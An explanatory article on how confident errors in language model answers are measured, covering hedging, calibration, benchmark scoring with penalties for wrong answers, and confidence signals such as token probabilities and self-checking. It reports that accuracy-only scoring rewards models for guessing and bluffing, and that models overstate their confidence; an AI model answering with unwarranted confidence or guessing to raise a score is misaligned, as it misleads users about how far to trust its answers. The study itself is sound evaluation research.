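# Confident errors in AI model outputs: how they are measured and how much human checking they cause

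## What a confident error is and why it creates checking work

A confident error is a wrong statement that a language model gives without any hedge, warning or refusal that would prompt the reader to check it. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write true and false sentences with the same fluency. Suppose someone preparing a briefing asks an assistant for ten facts about a town, such as its population, the year its museum opened and the name of its mayor, and gets nine right answers and one wrong one. Because nothing in the text shows which answer is wrong, anyone who needs all ten to be right has to check all ten.

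Nine in ten is a realistic accuracy rate. According to The Decoder's April 2026 article *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the start-up Oumi analysed 4,326 Google searches for the New York Times and found that Google's AI-written search summaries were correct 91% of the time with Gemini 3, up from 85% with Gemini 2. Google disputes the study. Google also warns under every summary that AI responses may include mistakes. The warning is true, but it does little to help a reader with ten facts find the wrong ones, because it appears under every answer, right or wrong.

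### The terms

A hedge is wording that marks a statement as uncertain. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, gives "I think" and "It might be" as examples for when a model has a leading guess with a decent chance of being wrong. When the model has no leading guess, the example is "I don't know", which is an abstention, or declining to answer.

Asking the user what they meant is also a way of abstaining, but graders can easily miss this. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They asked each question twice, once in full and once with its key reference removed, so a question about which tribe Geronimo led became one about which tribe "this chief" led. Two raters graded the replies and agreed on 92.5% of a shared sample, but both had marked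 many requests for clarification as wrong answers, so the team relabeled 247 replies as abstentions before the analysis.

"Confident" here describes a response's wording, not what goes on inside the model. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, likewise count a response as confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty, so a plain statement qualifies. When Sadi and colleagues sorted wrong answers by tone, only 2.1% used assertive words such as "definitely". Another 73.2% fell into a middle level that includes both plain statements and mild qualifiers such as "likely", so the share of errors stated without any hedge is somewhat lower than these figures suggest. A reader who looks only for assertive wording would still miss nearly all of these errors.

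Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often statements made with that confidence are right. If a model attaches "90% sure" to a hundred statements and ninety of them are true, it is well calibrated at that level. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character the company wants its Claude models to have, asks for calibrated uncertainty based on evidence. It also says that Claude should convey beliefs with neither more nor less confidence than it has. These are separate requirements, because a model could report its confidence faithfully and still be wrong if that confidence is misplaced.

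Good calibration is not enough to reduce the reader's checking. If a model gives ten facts, each labeled "90% sure", and one is false, that is about what a calibrated model should produce, but the reader still has to check all ten. To save work, the model has to express more doubt about the false fact than about the true ones. Researchers call this property discrimination, and a model can have either calibration or discrimination without the other.

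"Hallucination" is a more familiar term than "confident error", but researchers use it loosely. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, use it to mean "confident, plausible falsehoods". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about an earlier version of the same research, first defines hallucinations as untrue answers that a model gives confidently, but elsewhere as "plausible but false statements", which leaves out confidence. In its results table, the hallucination rate is the rate of all wrong answers. Kim and colleagues audited papers from five major conferences with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and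 4 said that their own work had done so.

Under the broader definitions, a hallucination can be hedged. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) reports tests of 17 models on requests for code that no one could write correctly, because the task is theoretically impossible or involves something plausible that does not exist. Of the responses that counted as hallucinations, 66% were confident fabrications. In another 19%, the model indicated that something was wrong but wrote the code anyway. This hedged share was 29% among the three models that hallucinated least and 4% among the two oldest, so counting hallucinations alone would hide a difference that matters a good deal to whoever has to review the code.

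Many confident errors involve no invention. In one Model Spec example, a user asks for the population of Paraguay and the model gives the 2022 census figure of 6,109,644 as the current one. The figure is real but out of date. In another example, the model gives a confident wrong solution to a hard geometry problem because of a mistake in the working. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) draws on a distinction between factuality errors, which conflict with facts about the world, and faithfulness errors, which involve the text or instructions that the user supplied. A summary that misstates a clause of the user's contract is a faithfulness error. These errors have different causes and remedies, but in each case the reader sees a wrong sentence with nothing in it to prompt a check.

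### Three rates from the same hundred questions

The table below sorts an assistant's answers by whether they are right or wrong and by how the assistant presents them. The example uses invented counts for an assistant that received 100 questions.

| | Stated plainly | Hedged | Abstained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 54 | 12 | – | 66 |
| Wrong | 6 | 18 | – | 24 |
| No answer | – | – | 10 | 10 |
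| Total | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all questions the assistant answers correctly, here 66%. The overall error rate is the share it answers wrongly, here 24%. The confident error rate is the share of wrong answers among only the outputs that carry no warning, here 6 out of 60, or 10%.

If the developer then removes every hedge and changes nothing else, the assistant still gets 66 questions right and 24 wrong, so accuracy and the overall error rate don't change. But the confident error rate rises to 24 out of 90, about 27%, because all 90 answers now look equally confident. With the hedges, a reader could find 18 of the 24 errors by checking only the 30 hedged answers. Without them, a reader picking answers at random would have to check about 68 to expect to find as many.

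The confident error rate is the share of unhedged answers that are wrong. It differs from the share of wrong answers that are unhedged, which is 6 out of 24, or 25%, in the table. Sadi and colleagues report both for their five models. They found that 40.2% of unhedged answers were wrong and 75.3% of wrong answers were unhedged. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, so a hedge did carry some information. But based on their counts, the error rate across all the answers the models attempted was about 44%, so a reader who set aside every hedged answer would have faced an error rate only about four percentage points lower.

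These rates are far too high to represent everyday use. Half of the prompts deliberately left out information, some questions came from a test that exploits common misconceptions, and 14 of the 142 questions referred to answer options that the models never saw. The team ran the reasoning models at their lowest reasoning setting and tested no proprietary systems. The finding that hedging is a weak signal is more informative than the rates.

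Real products with similar accuracy can also differ greatly in how often they give wrong answers. OpenAI's 2025 post compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly, slightly more than the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini at 22%. But o4-mini got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. Of the questions each model answered, o4-mini got about 76% wrong and gpt-5-thinking-mini about 54%. These figures are not confident error rates in the strict sense, because the comparison does not separate hedged answers from plain ones.

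OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the five possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The last three all score zero on accuracy, and Kalai and colleagues argue that tests scored this way therefore reward guessing.

### From a wrong answer to a missed one

An error reaches someone's work in steps. The model gets something wrong. The output carries a warning or lacks one. A person decides whether to check, and the check either catches the error or misses it. For errors without a warning, the steps combine into a simple product:

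errors that get through = unmarked wrong answers × (1 − share checked × detection rate)

The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that a human checker catches. If the reader checks a random half of the plain answers and catches 80% of the errors among them, then on average 6 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) = 3.6 of the 6 unmarked wrong answers in the table get through.

In an interview with The Atlantic of 24 February 2026, quoted at length on the economics blog Conversable Economist, the mathematician Terence Tao said that AI tools usually give no good indication of how confident they are in an answer, or else profess complete certainty. He has no objection to tentative proposals, which mathematicians make to one another all the time, but "it's important to flag that you're uncertain about it". Tao was describing his own experience, but Sadi and colleagues measured how often models gave such warnings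 when questions had missing references. The models asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of these questions and answered the rest, and 52.0% of those answers were wrong. Only 27 of the 471 answers noted the missing context or named the assumption behind them. The models hedged wrong answers to these questions only slightly more often than wrong answers to the complete questions (27.3% against 22.3%), and the difference is small enough to be chance.

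Without a warning that an output may be wrong, readers have to decide whether to check it based on what else they know, such as the stakes or the tool's track record. The blog's own comment on Tao is that people can hand a job over entirely only when they are sure of the result, as they are when a spreadsheet does arithmetic. Otherwise, someone has to check the output, which takes time even if they find no errors.

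Checking an answer against its linked sources doesn't always settle whether it is correct. In the Oumi analysis, the sources that Google's summaries linked to did not support 56% of the correct answers given with Gemini 3, up from 37% with Gemini 2, so checking became harder while accuracy improved. The Miami Herald's account of the analysis gives an example about the opening of the Bob Marley Museum. One linked page was a travel blog with inexact information, and another was a Wikipedia page that gave the founding year as both 1986 and 1987, so a reader who followed those links would have spent time without settling the question.

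Asking the model again takes less work, and sometimes it exposes the error. When OpenAI's researchers asked a chatbot for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, it gave three different answers, all wrong, and the disagreement would have alerted anyone who asked more than once. But repeating the question doesn't expose an error that stays the same each time, and the consistent answers may even reassure the person asking. Kim and colleagues reserve the term "confabulation" for wrong answers that persist under every rephrasing they try, without the model ever expressing doubt.

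AI tools may be hallucinating less, but their remaining errors are harder to catch than obvious mistakes, according to Axios' May 2026 news report *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*. These errors appear in polished language, such as plausible citations or mostly correct summaries. Professional writers miss them too. The New York Times found made-up or misattributed quotations in a book about how AI reshapes reality, and a reporter who covers AI lost his job for publishing quotations that an AI tool had invented. Double-checking can also use up the time the tools save. Dan Klein, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Axios that the lower error count did not reassure him, and compared the remaining errors to the underwater part of an iceberg.

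Axios supports this with cases and expert opinion but does not measure whether errors have become harder to spot. There is reason to expect it, though. Kim and colleagues point out that as models admit uncertainty more often, the errors left over are mostly confident ones. The other part of the worry is that people who see fewer mistakes will stop looking for them. In the example above, 3.6 of the 6 unmarked errors got through when users checked half of the answers. If a better model makes only 3 such errors but its users stop checking altogether, all 3 get through, so halving the errors reduces the number that reach someone's work by only a sixth.

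## Scoring answers so that wrong ones cost more than silence

To measure how often a model is wrong, testers usually ask it questions and compare its replies with an answer key. Many tests record only right or wrong. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses four grades, illustrated with a question about the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place. A reply of "24.8" is correct. "25" is partially correct, because it is accurate but less detailed than the question requires, and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain without checking a table, the grade is "not attempted", which is an abstention.

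Hedged guesses are harder to classify. In one grading example, a model replies that it does not know who proposed a philosophical thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct, but the reply is graded "not attempted" because the model said it didn't know. "I think it was Goldman" contains no such admission, so it would presumably be graded incorrect, just as a flat assertion would. This matters less because models are told to give only the answer, without explanation, which leaves little room for hedging. Most wrong answers on this test are therefore likely to be confident errors.

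Accuracy gives a wrong answer and an abstention the same score, zero. In the September 2025 paper behind OpenAI's post on hallucination, Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang prove that abstaining is never the best choice under such scoring, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. A random guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" has none. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore one that has the same knowledge but abstains when unsure.

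Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks the team examined grade replies strictly as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate replies on a ten-point scale, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains made-up facts. The team concludes that training models to do well on these tests trains them to bluff.

This argument is about incentives, which don't fully determine how a model behaves. OpenAI built both o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini when most leaderboards ranked models by accuracy, but only the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained often.

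### How large the penalty should be

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *k* points. A model that has a chance *p* of being right can expect this many points from answering:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × k

Answering beats abstaining when this is more than zero, which means when *p* is greater than *k*(1 − *p*). Collecting the terms in *p* gives the rule:

answer only if p > k / (1 + k)

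With no penalty, the threshold is zero and every guess pays. With a penalty of 1, a guess pays only if it is more likely right than wrong. A tester who wants answers only above some confidence target *t* can set *k*/(1 + *k*) equal to *t* and solve for the penalty, which gives *k* = *t*/(1 − *t*). A target of 50% needs a penalty of 1, a target of 75% needs 3 and a target of 90% needs 9. (The OpenAI paper prints 2 for the 75% target, but a penalty of 2 corresponds to a target of two-thirds.)

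The invented assistant from the previous section answered 60 questions plainly, with 54 right and 6 wrong, and hedged on another 30, with 12 right and 18 wrong. If it had abstained on those 30, its accuracy would have fallen from 66% to 54%. With a penalty of 1, however, its score would have risen from 42 points to 48, because only 40% of the hedged answers were right. With a penalty of 9, even the plain answers, 90% of which were right, would score zero overall, since the assistant would gain 54 points for the right ones and lose 54 for the wrong ones. That penalty suits a user for whom one wrong answer cancels the benefit of nine right ones.

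India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams have subtracted points for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. The OpenAI team wants AI testers to go further and write the confidence target and the penalty into each question. If the penalty is unstated, raising it favors models that decline to answer more often, so the ranking partly depends on a number that the testers chose but left out of the questions. If it is stated, one model can do best at every target by answering fewer questions as the target rises. Testers can check whether a model does this by comparing its right and wrong answers at different targets.

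The team also wants these penalties added to mainstream tests such as SWE-bench, which grades software fixes. They expect a separate hallucination test to have little influence while most prominent tests still reward guessing.

Their scheme has limits, some of which they acknowledge. It treats all wrong answers as equally bad, although a wrong dosage matters more than a wrong middle name. The ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm, but that depends on the application and the user, so they use somewhat arbitrary thresholds and state them openly. The rule also works only if the model's estimate of its chance of being correct is roughly accurate.

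### Why pretraining produces false statements

Scoring may explain why models keep guessing, but the OpenAI team traces the origin of false statements to pretraining. In this first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a very large body of text. The team argues that pretraining would produce errors even if every sentence in that text were true.

Their argument connects writing true statements with recognizing them. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half of them random false ones. A language model can sort this pile, because it assigns a probability to every statement: those above a cutoff go in the "valid" pile and the rest in the "false" pile. A model that sorts badly has given too much probability to false statements or too little to true ones, and it will write false statements at a corresponding rate. The team proves that

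rate of false statements ≥ 2 × rate of sorting mistakes − two corrections

The first correction is the number of valid statements divided by the number of false ones. It is tiny for a question about someone's birthday, which has 364 wrong answers. The second correction measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cutoff and those statements' share of the training text. Ordinary pretraining pushes this gap toward zero, because a model with a large gap could fit the text better just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

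Sorting is hardest for facts that follow no pattern. A model can't infer a person's birthday from their name or from other people's birthdays. The team derives a more specific bound for such facts from Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations occurring exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of how much the sample has missed. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong after pretraining. The exact bound is lower by a term that shrinks as the data grow, from about 12 percentage points with a million training examples to about 1.5 with 100 million.

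*Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper that builds on a 2024 framework by Kalai and Vempala, points out that the framework does not define truth apart from the source documents. Under that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it wrote a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. This objection applies less to the 2025 paper, which divides plausible statements into valid and false ones and allows a statement to be valid without appearing in the training text. But the team assumes that division and does not say how to draw it for disputed or ambiguous claims.

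The result also applies only to models fresh from pretraining, while the products people use have had further training that can change when they answer. The OpenAI team itself rejects the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers, which replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never make anything up, though it would imitate the training text poorly. The bound counts all false statements, even those the model marks as doubtful. It therefore gives a good reason to expect errors on rarely mentioned facts, but it does not predict the confident error rate of a finished product.

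### AA-Omniscience and its metrics

SimpleQA, the test on which OpenAI compared o4-mini with gpt-5-thinking-mini, was an early attempt to score abstentions separately. Jason Wei and colleagues introduced it in 2024. Two of its metrics were the share of attempted questions that a model got right and the F-score, which is the harmonic mean of that share and the share of all questions the model got right. The F-score equals twice the number of right answers divided by the sum of the number of questions and the number of attempts. A guess therefore raises it on average whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. By this formula, gpt-5-thinking-mini had an F-score of about 30%, so guessing would have raised its score on average whenever the chance of being right was above about 15%.

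Wei and colleagues also suggested subtracting a penalty for each wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, adopted that idea for their AA-Omniscience benchmark. The original version, from November 2025, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated system using OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or discarded the ambiguous ones. For example, one question asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law, and the system changed it to ask for the Privy Council case decided in 2020. The team also tried the questions on models from many developers to make sure they were hard enough.

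The December 2026 scores come from version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had already published. It also added new questions and corrected others that were ambiguous or contained errors. Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

Besides accuracy, Artificial Analysis reports two metrics:

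net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partial + abstained)

The net score runs from −100 to 100 and uses a penalty of 1, so a guess raises the expected score if it is more likely right than wrong. The models are told only that admitting ignorance is better than getting the answer wrong. The OpenAI team warned about leaving the threshold unstated in this way. A model that abstained on every question would score zero, which would have placed it fourth of 36 in November 2025. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could cut the penalty to 0.5. That would make abstaining on every question less competitive, but it would also lower the threshold for guessing from one-half to one-third.

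The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it leaves out the questions that the model got right. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, defines it as incorrect answers divided by total answers. But the same passage gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which can't both be shares of the same total. The 88% applies to the 46% of questions that the model did not get right, so the model answered about 40% of all questions wrongly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the model's successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was about as accurate but had a hallucination rate of 50%.

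### The December 2026 scores

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its "Max" reasoning setting, leads both the accuracy ranking, with 79%, and the net score ranking, with 67, on the company's results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Subtracting the net score from the accuracy gives the share of questions it answered wrongly, which is 12%. The remaining 9% are partial answers and abstentions. The hallucination rate is therefore 12 out of 21, or about 57%. (Both published scores are rounded, so the exact rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%.)

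Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 4.2%, the lowest among models that answer at least 45% of questions correctly (Voss, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*). Its accuracy is therefore at least 45%. Its net score can't be higher than 64, because three settings of Fable 5.2 take the top three places with 67, 65 and 64. At a hallucination rate of 4.2%, a net score of 64 or less means an accuracy of no more than about 66%.

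The table compares Fable with Carbon at two accuracies near the ends of this range. The last row shows the scores for the same answers with a penalty of 9.

| Per 100 questions | Fable 5.2 (Max) | Carbon, if 45% accurate | Carbon, if 65% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 79 | 45 | 65 |
| Wrong | 12 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Partial or abstained | 9 | 52.7 | 33.5 |
| Net score (penalty 1) | 67 | 43 | 64 |
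| Hallucination rate | 57% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers | 13% | 5% | 2% |
| Score with penalty 9 | −29 | 24 | 52 |

Fable scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer equals the credit for a right one. Carbon moves ahead once the penalty exceeds about 1.3 times the credit if Carbon is 65% accurate, or about 3.5 times if it is 45% accurate. For a buyer who would want at least 90% confidence before acting on an answer, the appropriate penalty is well above both thresholds. But the last row only rescores answers that the models gave without being told of such a penalty. Fable might have abstained more often if its instructions had mentioned it.

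Artificial Analysis combines the same results differently in its Intelligence Index, an overall ranking of models. The index leaves out the net score and gives accuracy twice the weight of the non-hallucination rate, which is 100% minus the hallucination rate. With those weights, Carbon would rank above Fable if its accuracy were above about 53%. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked Carbon first on AA-Omniscience among the models then in the index.

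News reports also disagreed about Carbon's hallucination rate. In *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*, Franzen (2026) reported that it was higher than the rate for Argon, Google's previous flagship. Six days later, in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, Martindale (2026) called Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate. The reasoning setting may explain the difference. Artificial Analysis' launch results were for Carbon with high reasoning, while its December page puts Carbon with medium reasoning just ahead of Argon with high reasoning, both at 4%. Buyers should therefore check the score for the setting they plan to use.

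The share of wrong answers among the answers a model gives is the most useful number for deciding how much to check, although Artificial Analysis does not headline it. It is the closest the benchmark comes to a confident error rate. Leaving out partial answers, it is about 13% for Fable and between 2% and 5% for Carbon. But Carbon gives no full answer to between a third and just over half of the questions, and someone has to find those answers elsewhere. A buyer who plans to check everything may prefer Fable, which supplies more right answers to confirm.

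A low hallucination rate is weak evidence that a model is reliable. In November 2025 Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate of the models that Jackson and colleagues tested, 26%, but its accuracy was only 16%. It answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, so more of its answers were wrong than right. The third-lowest rate in December 2026 is 8%, for LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, judging by its name. Small models can do well on this metric even if they know very little, as long as they decline to answer most of the questions they don't know the answer to.

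The model with the highest overall score may also not be the best in every subject. In the November 2025 results, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score overall and led in law and software engineering, but GPT-5.1 did best on business questions and Grok 4 on health. A hospital choosing by overall score would have missed the model that scored highest on health.

### Graders, private questions and web search

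All of these figures depend on grades given by another language model. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash because its grades matched human grades better than the three other models they tried, but they do not report how often it disagreed with people. Version 1.1 uses GPT-5.6 Luna. Some of the grading rules are hard to apply consistently. In the original instructions, "100.2 million" is correct when the key has "100 million", but "28.1 million" is only partially correct when the key has 28.

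Grading mistakes matter most for the models with the fewest errors. If the grader marked 1% of right answers as incorrect, Fable's hallucination rate would rise only slightly, from about 57% to 59%. Carbon's would rise from 4.2% to about 6%, a relative increase of two-fifths, assuming Carbon is 65% accurate. Errors in the answer key have the same effect. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that using GPT-5 to write and filter the questions could introduce another bias, because the wording may suit models from the same family.

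Artificial Analysis keeps most of the questions private so that developers can't train models on the answers. It publishes a sample, which lets outsiders see what the questions are like and run a smaller version of the test. When version 1.1 launched in October 2026, the company compared net scores on the public and private questions for 86 models. The scores had a correlation of 0.991, and the public scores were on average 0.2 points lower. Developers had had little time to train on the new questions by then, so the comparison mainly shows that the two sets are equally hard. If public scores later rose above private ones, that would be a sign that models had memorized the public questions. Keeping most questions private also prevents outsiders from checking most of the answer key for mistakes.

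The models take the test without web search or any other tool, so it measures what they can recall. Its error rates could be far too high or too low for the many products that do search. The test also uses only English questions, often from American and British sources, and leaves out easy ones, so its rates are not estimates of how often models make errors in ordinary use.

Recall still matters when a model can search, because the model needs to know what to look for. *AA-Omniscience* (Artificial Analysis, 2025) gives the example of a question about MCP, a software term short for Model Context Protocol. A model that doesn't know the term might search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead. Knowing when to abstain also helps, since a model that recognizes a gap in its knowledge can look up the answer instead of guessing. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest that models like Claude 4.5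 Haiku, which know less but abstain more, may work well with search tools. Search does not remove the incentive to guess, however, because when it finds nothing useful, a test that scores only accuracy still gives a point for a lucky guess and none for "I don't know".

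## Measuring how sure a model is, and whether that is justified

A model either abstains or answers, so a graded confidence signal could be more useful to a checker than abstention because it would rank answers from safest to most doubtful. Researchers can get such a signal from the model's internal probabilities, from what the model writes, or from how it responds when asked again. To help a checker, the signal must also discriminate, meaning that it tends to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. The most widely reported measure of confidence does not test this.

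### Calibration error, the Brier score and AUROC

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy. The tester sorts answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and calculates:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of all answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

An ECE of zero means perfect calibration. The result depends on how the tester draws the bins, and overconfidence and underconfidence within one bin cancel out. ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so researchers often report overconfidence too, measured as average confidence minus accuracy.

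The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right and the model states a confidence of *c*, the expected score is

(c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is zero only when *c* equals *p*, so a model scores best by reporting its true chance of being right. The second term is small when *p* is close to 0 or 1. The Brier score therefore rewards calibration, but it also rewards answers that are almost certainly right or almost certainly wrong, as long as the model's confidence matches.

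AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A useless confidence score has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

Suppose three models each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. Model A assigns 80% confidence to every answer. Model B assigns 95% confidence to 80 answers, of which 76 are right. It assigns 20% confidence to the other 20, of which 4 are right. Model C gives the same answers as B but assigns 99% confidence where B assigns 95%, and 90% where B assigns 20%.

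| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Errors found by checking the 20 least confident answers | 4 on average | 16 | 16 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for every answer, so it doesn't help a checker, who has to pick 20 at random. Although Model C is badly overconfident, its doubtful answers still rank lowest, where a checker can find them. Even so, C's Brier score is slightly worse than A's.

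### Where a confidence signal comes from

A language model generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. For a multiple-choice question, a tester can read off the probabilities of A, B, C and D, rescale them to add up to 1 and take the largest as the model's confidence. For a longer answer, the tester can average the probabilities of its tokens. These methods take almost no extra computing, but the probabilities are not available for many commercial models.

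*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compares several signals of confidence in 23 versions of open models with up to 32 billion parameters, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. Token probabilities were the best calibrated on these questions. When a smaller group of models wrote free-form answers with no options to choose from, token probabilities had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.537, worse than the 0.490 for confidence judged from the wording of the answers. Both figures are very poor, with confidence differing from accuracy by about 50 percentage points on average.

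Token probabilities do worse in free text because they measure how likely a wording is, not how likely the content is to be true. In translation, a correct word may have a low probability because several good synonyms can compete for the same place, as Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026) explain in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*. Written reasoning causes the opposite problem, because once a model has written that the answer should be C, it will give C a high probability however poor the reasoning was. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem after committing in advance to analyse token probabilities, and reported the results with a warning in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*.

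Asking the model for a percentage works with any product and adds only a few tokens. But the model generates the percentage as text, like the rest of its answer, and the figures show some human habits, such as rounding. In the study by Michael and colleagues, 91.4% of the figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5, compared with 61.1% of those from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In Terranova and colleagues' multiple-choice test, stated percentages were the worst-calibrated signal. Some were below 25% for the model's own choice among four options, which is lower than the chance that a blind guess is right. Words may be better calibrated than numbers. When Marashian and colleagues asked two models to label each word of a translation on a scale from "very uncertain" to "very certain", the ECE was 0.12 and 0.09, compared with 0.26 and 0.24 when they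 asked for a number.

A tester can also ask the same question repeatedly, for example ten times, and measure the model's confidence as the share of replies that give the most common answer. This requires no access to the model's internals, but the model has to generate ten answers instead of one. The method works well for multiple-choice questions, but in free text a simple count would treat "1961" and "in the year 1961" as different answers.

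Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed in 2023, avoids this by first grouping replies that mean the same thing. In its simplest form, it is

semantic entropy = −sum over groups of (share of replies in the group) × log₂(share of replies in the group)

If all ten replies have the same meaning, the entropy is 0. If seven give one date, two give another and one gives a third, it is about 1.16, and if all ten differ it is about 3.32. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) reports that semantic uncertainty was the most robust of the signals it tested, but notes the computation needed to generate so many replies. Semantic uncertainty also misses errors that the model repeats every time.

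### Asking the model to check itself

A second pass takes less computation. In one more short call, the model is given its own answer and returns a yes or no on whether it is right. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, tested this with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, on 7,227 trivia questions from TriviaQA. The model answered 75.5% of the questions correctly. On the second pass, it confirmed 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones.

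Out of 1,000 such answers, 755 would be right and 245 wrong. The model would confirm about 740 of the right answers and 167 of the wrong ones. About 84% of the answers it rejected would be wrong, so a "no" is a strong warning. A "yes" is only mildly reassuring, because about 18% of the confirmed answers would be wrong, compared with 24.5% of all answers. Someone who checked only the 93 rejected answers would find 78 errors and miss the other 167.

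The model was better at rejecting wrong answers that the researchers had planted, especially implausible ones, than at rejecting its own errors. This is presumably because its own errors were the answers it had found most plausible. Giving the model a chance to answer again still raised its accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%.

The researchers also tried to predict whether the model would say yes or no. The log-probability of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.668 on its own and 0.832 when combined with the model's stated confidence. For predicting whether the answer was true, log-probability had an AUROC of 0.76 and stated confidence had 0.74. Stated confidence was better calibrated, however, with an ECE of 0.13 against 0.20. This reverses Terranova and colleagues' ranking of the two signals. The difference in format may explain the reversal, since TriviaQA asks for free-text answers and gives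 no options.

Researchers with access to a model's internals can train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Kumaran and colleagues took activations at the line break just after the answer, before the model had seen the request to check it. Their probe predicted the model's verdict with an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.908 for the best combination of other predictors, which included whether the answer was right. But a probe that predicted the verdict perfectly would still let through 68% of the errors. The probe was much worse at predicting whether a changed answer would be right, which is a more practical question. Its AUROC there was only 0.614, although the outward signals did no better than chance.

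A probe takes little compute to run, but someone has to train it on labeled examples for each model, and users of a closed model can't do this.

How strongly an answer is worded is the only confidence signal that every reader has. Researchers turn this into a number by using another language model as a judge or by looking up how people have rated similar phrases. Terranova and colleagues asked up to ten people per language to give the lowest and highest confidence that each of 80 answers seemed to express. For English, the average range was 39% to 61%, so a hedge corresponds more to a range of probabilities than to a single one. A later section covers how readers act on hedges.

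### How overconfident models are

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 and found that the models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. The gap between confidence and accuracy differed greatly between easy and hard questions. To vary difficulty while keeping the task the same, the team asked models to guess the age at which a person of a given sex who had reached a given age would die, and to state their confidence that the guess would be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The true probabilities came from US life tables. The models were 34.2% confident for the one-year range, where the true chance was 9.6%, and 80.5% confident for the 20-year range, where it was 92.0%.

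People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. It arises when confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. Reasoning models adjusted their confidence better than chat models did. Their stated confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with the true chance, compared with 0.48 for the chat models.

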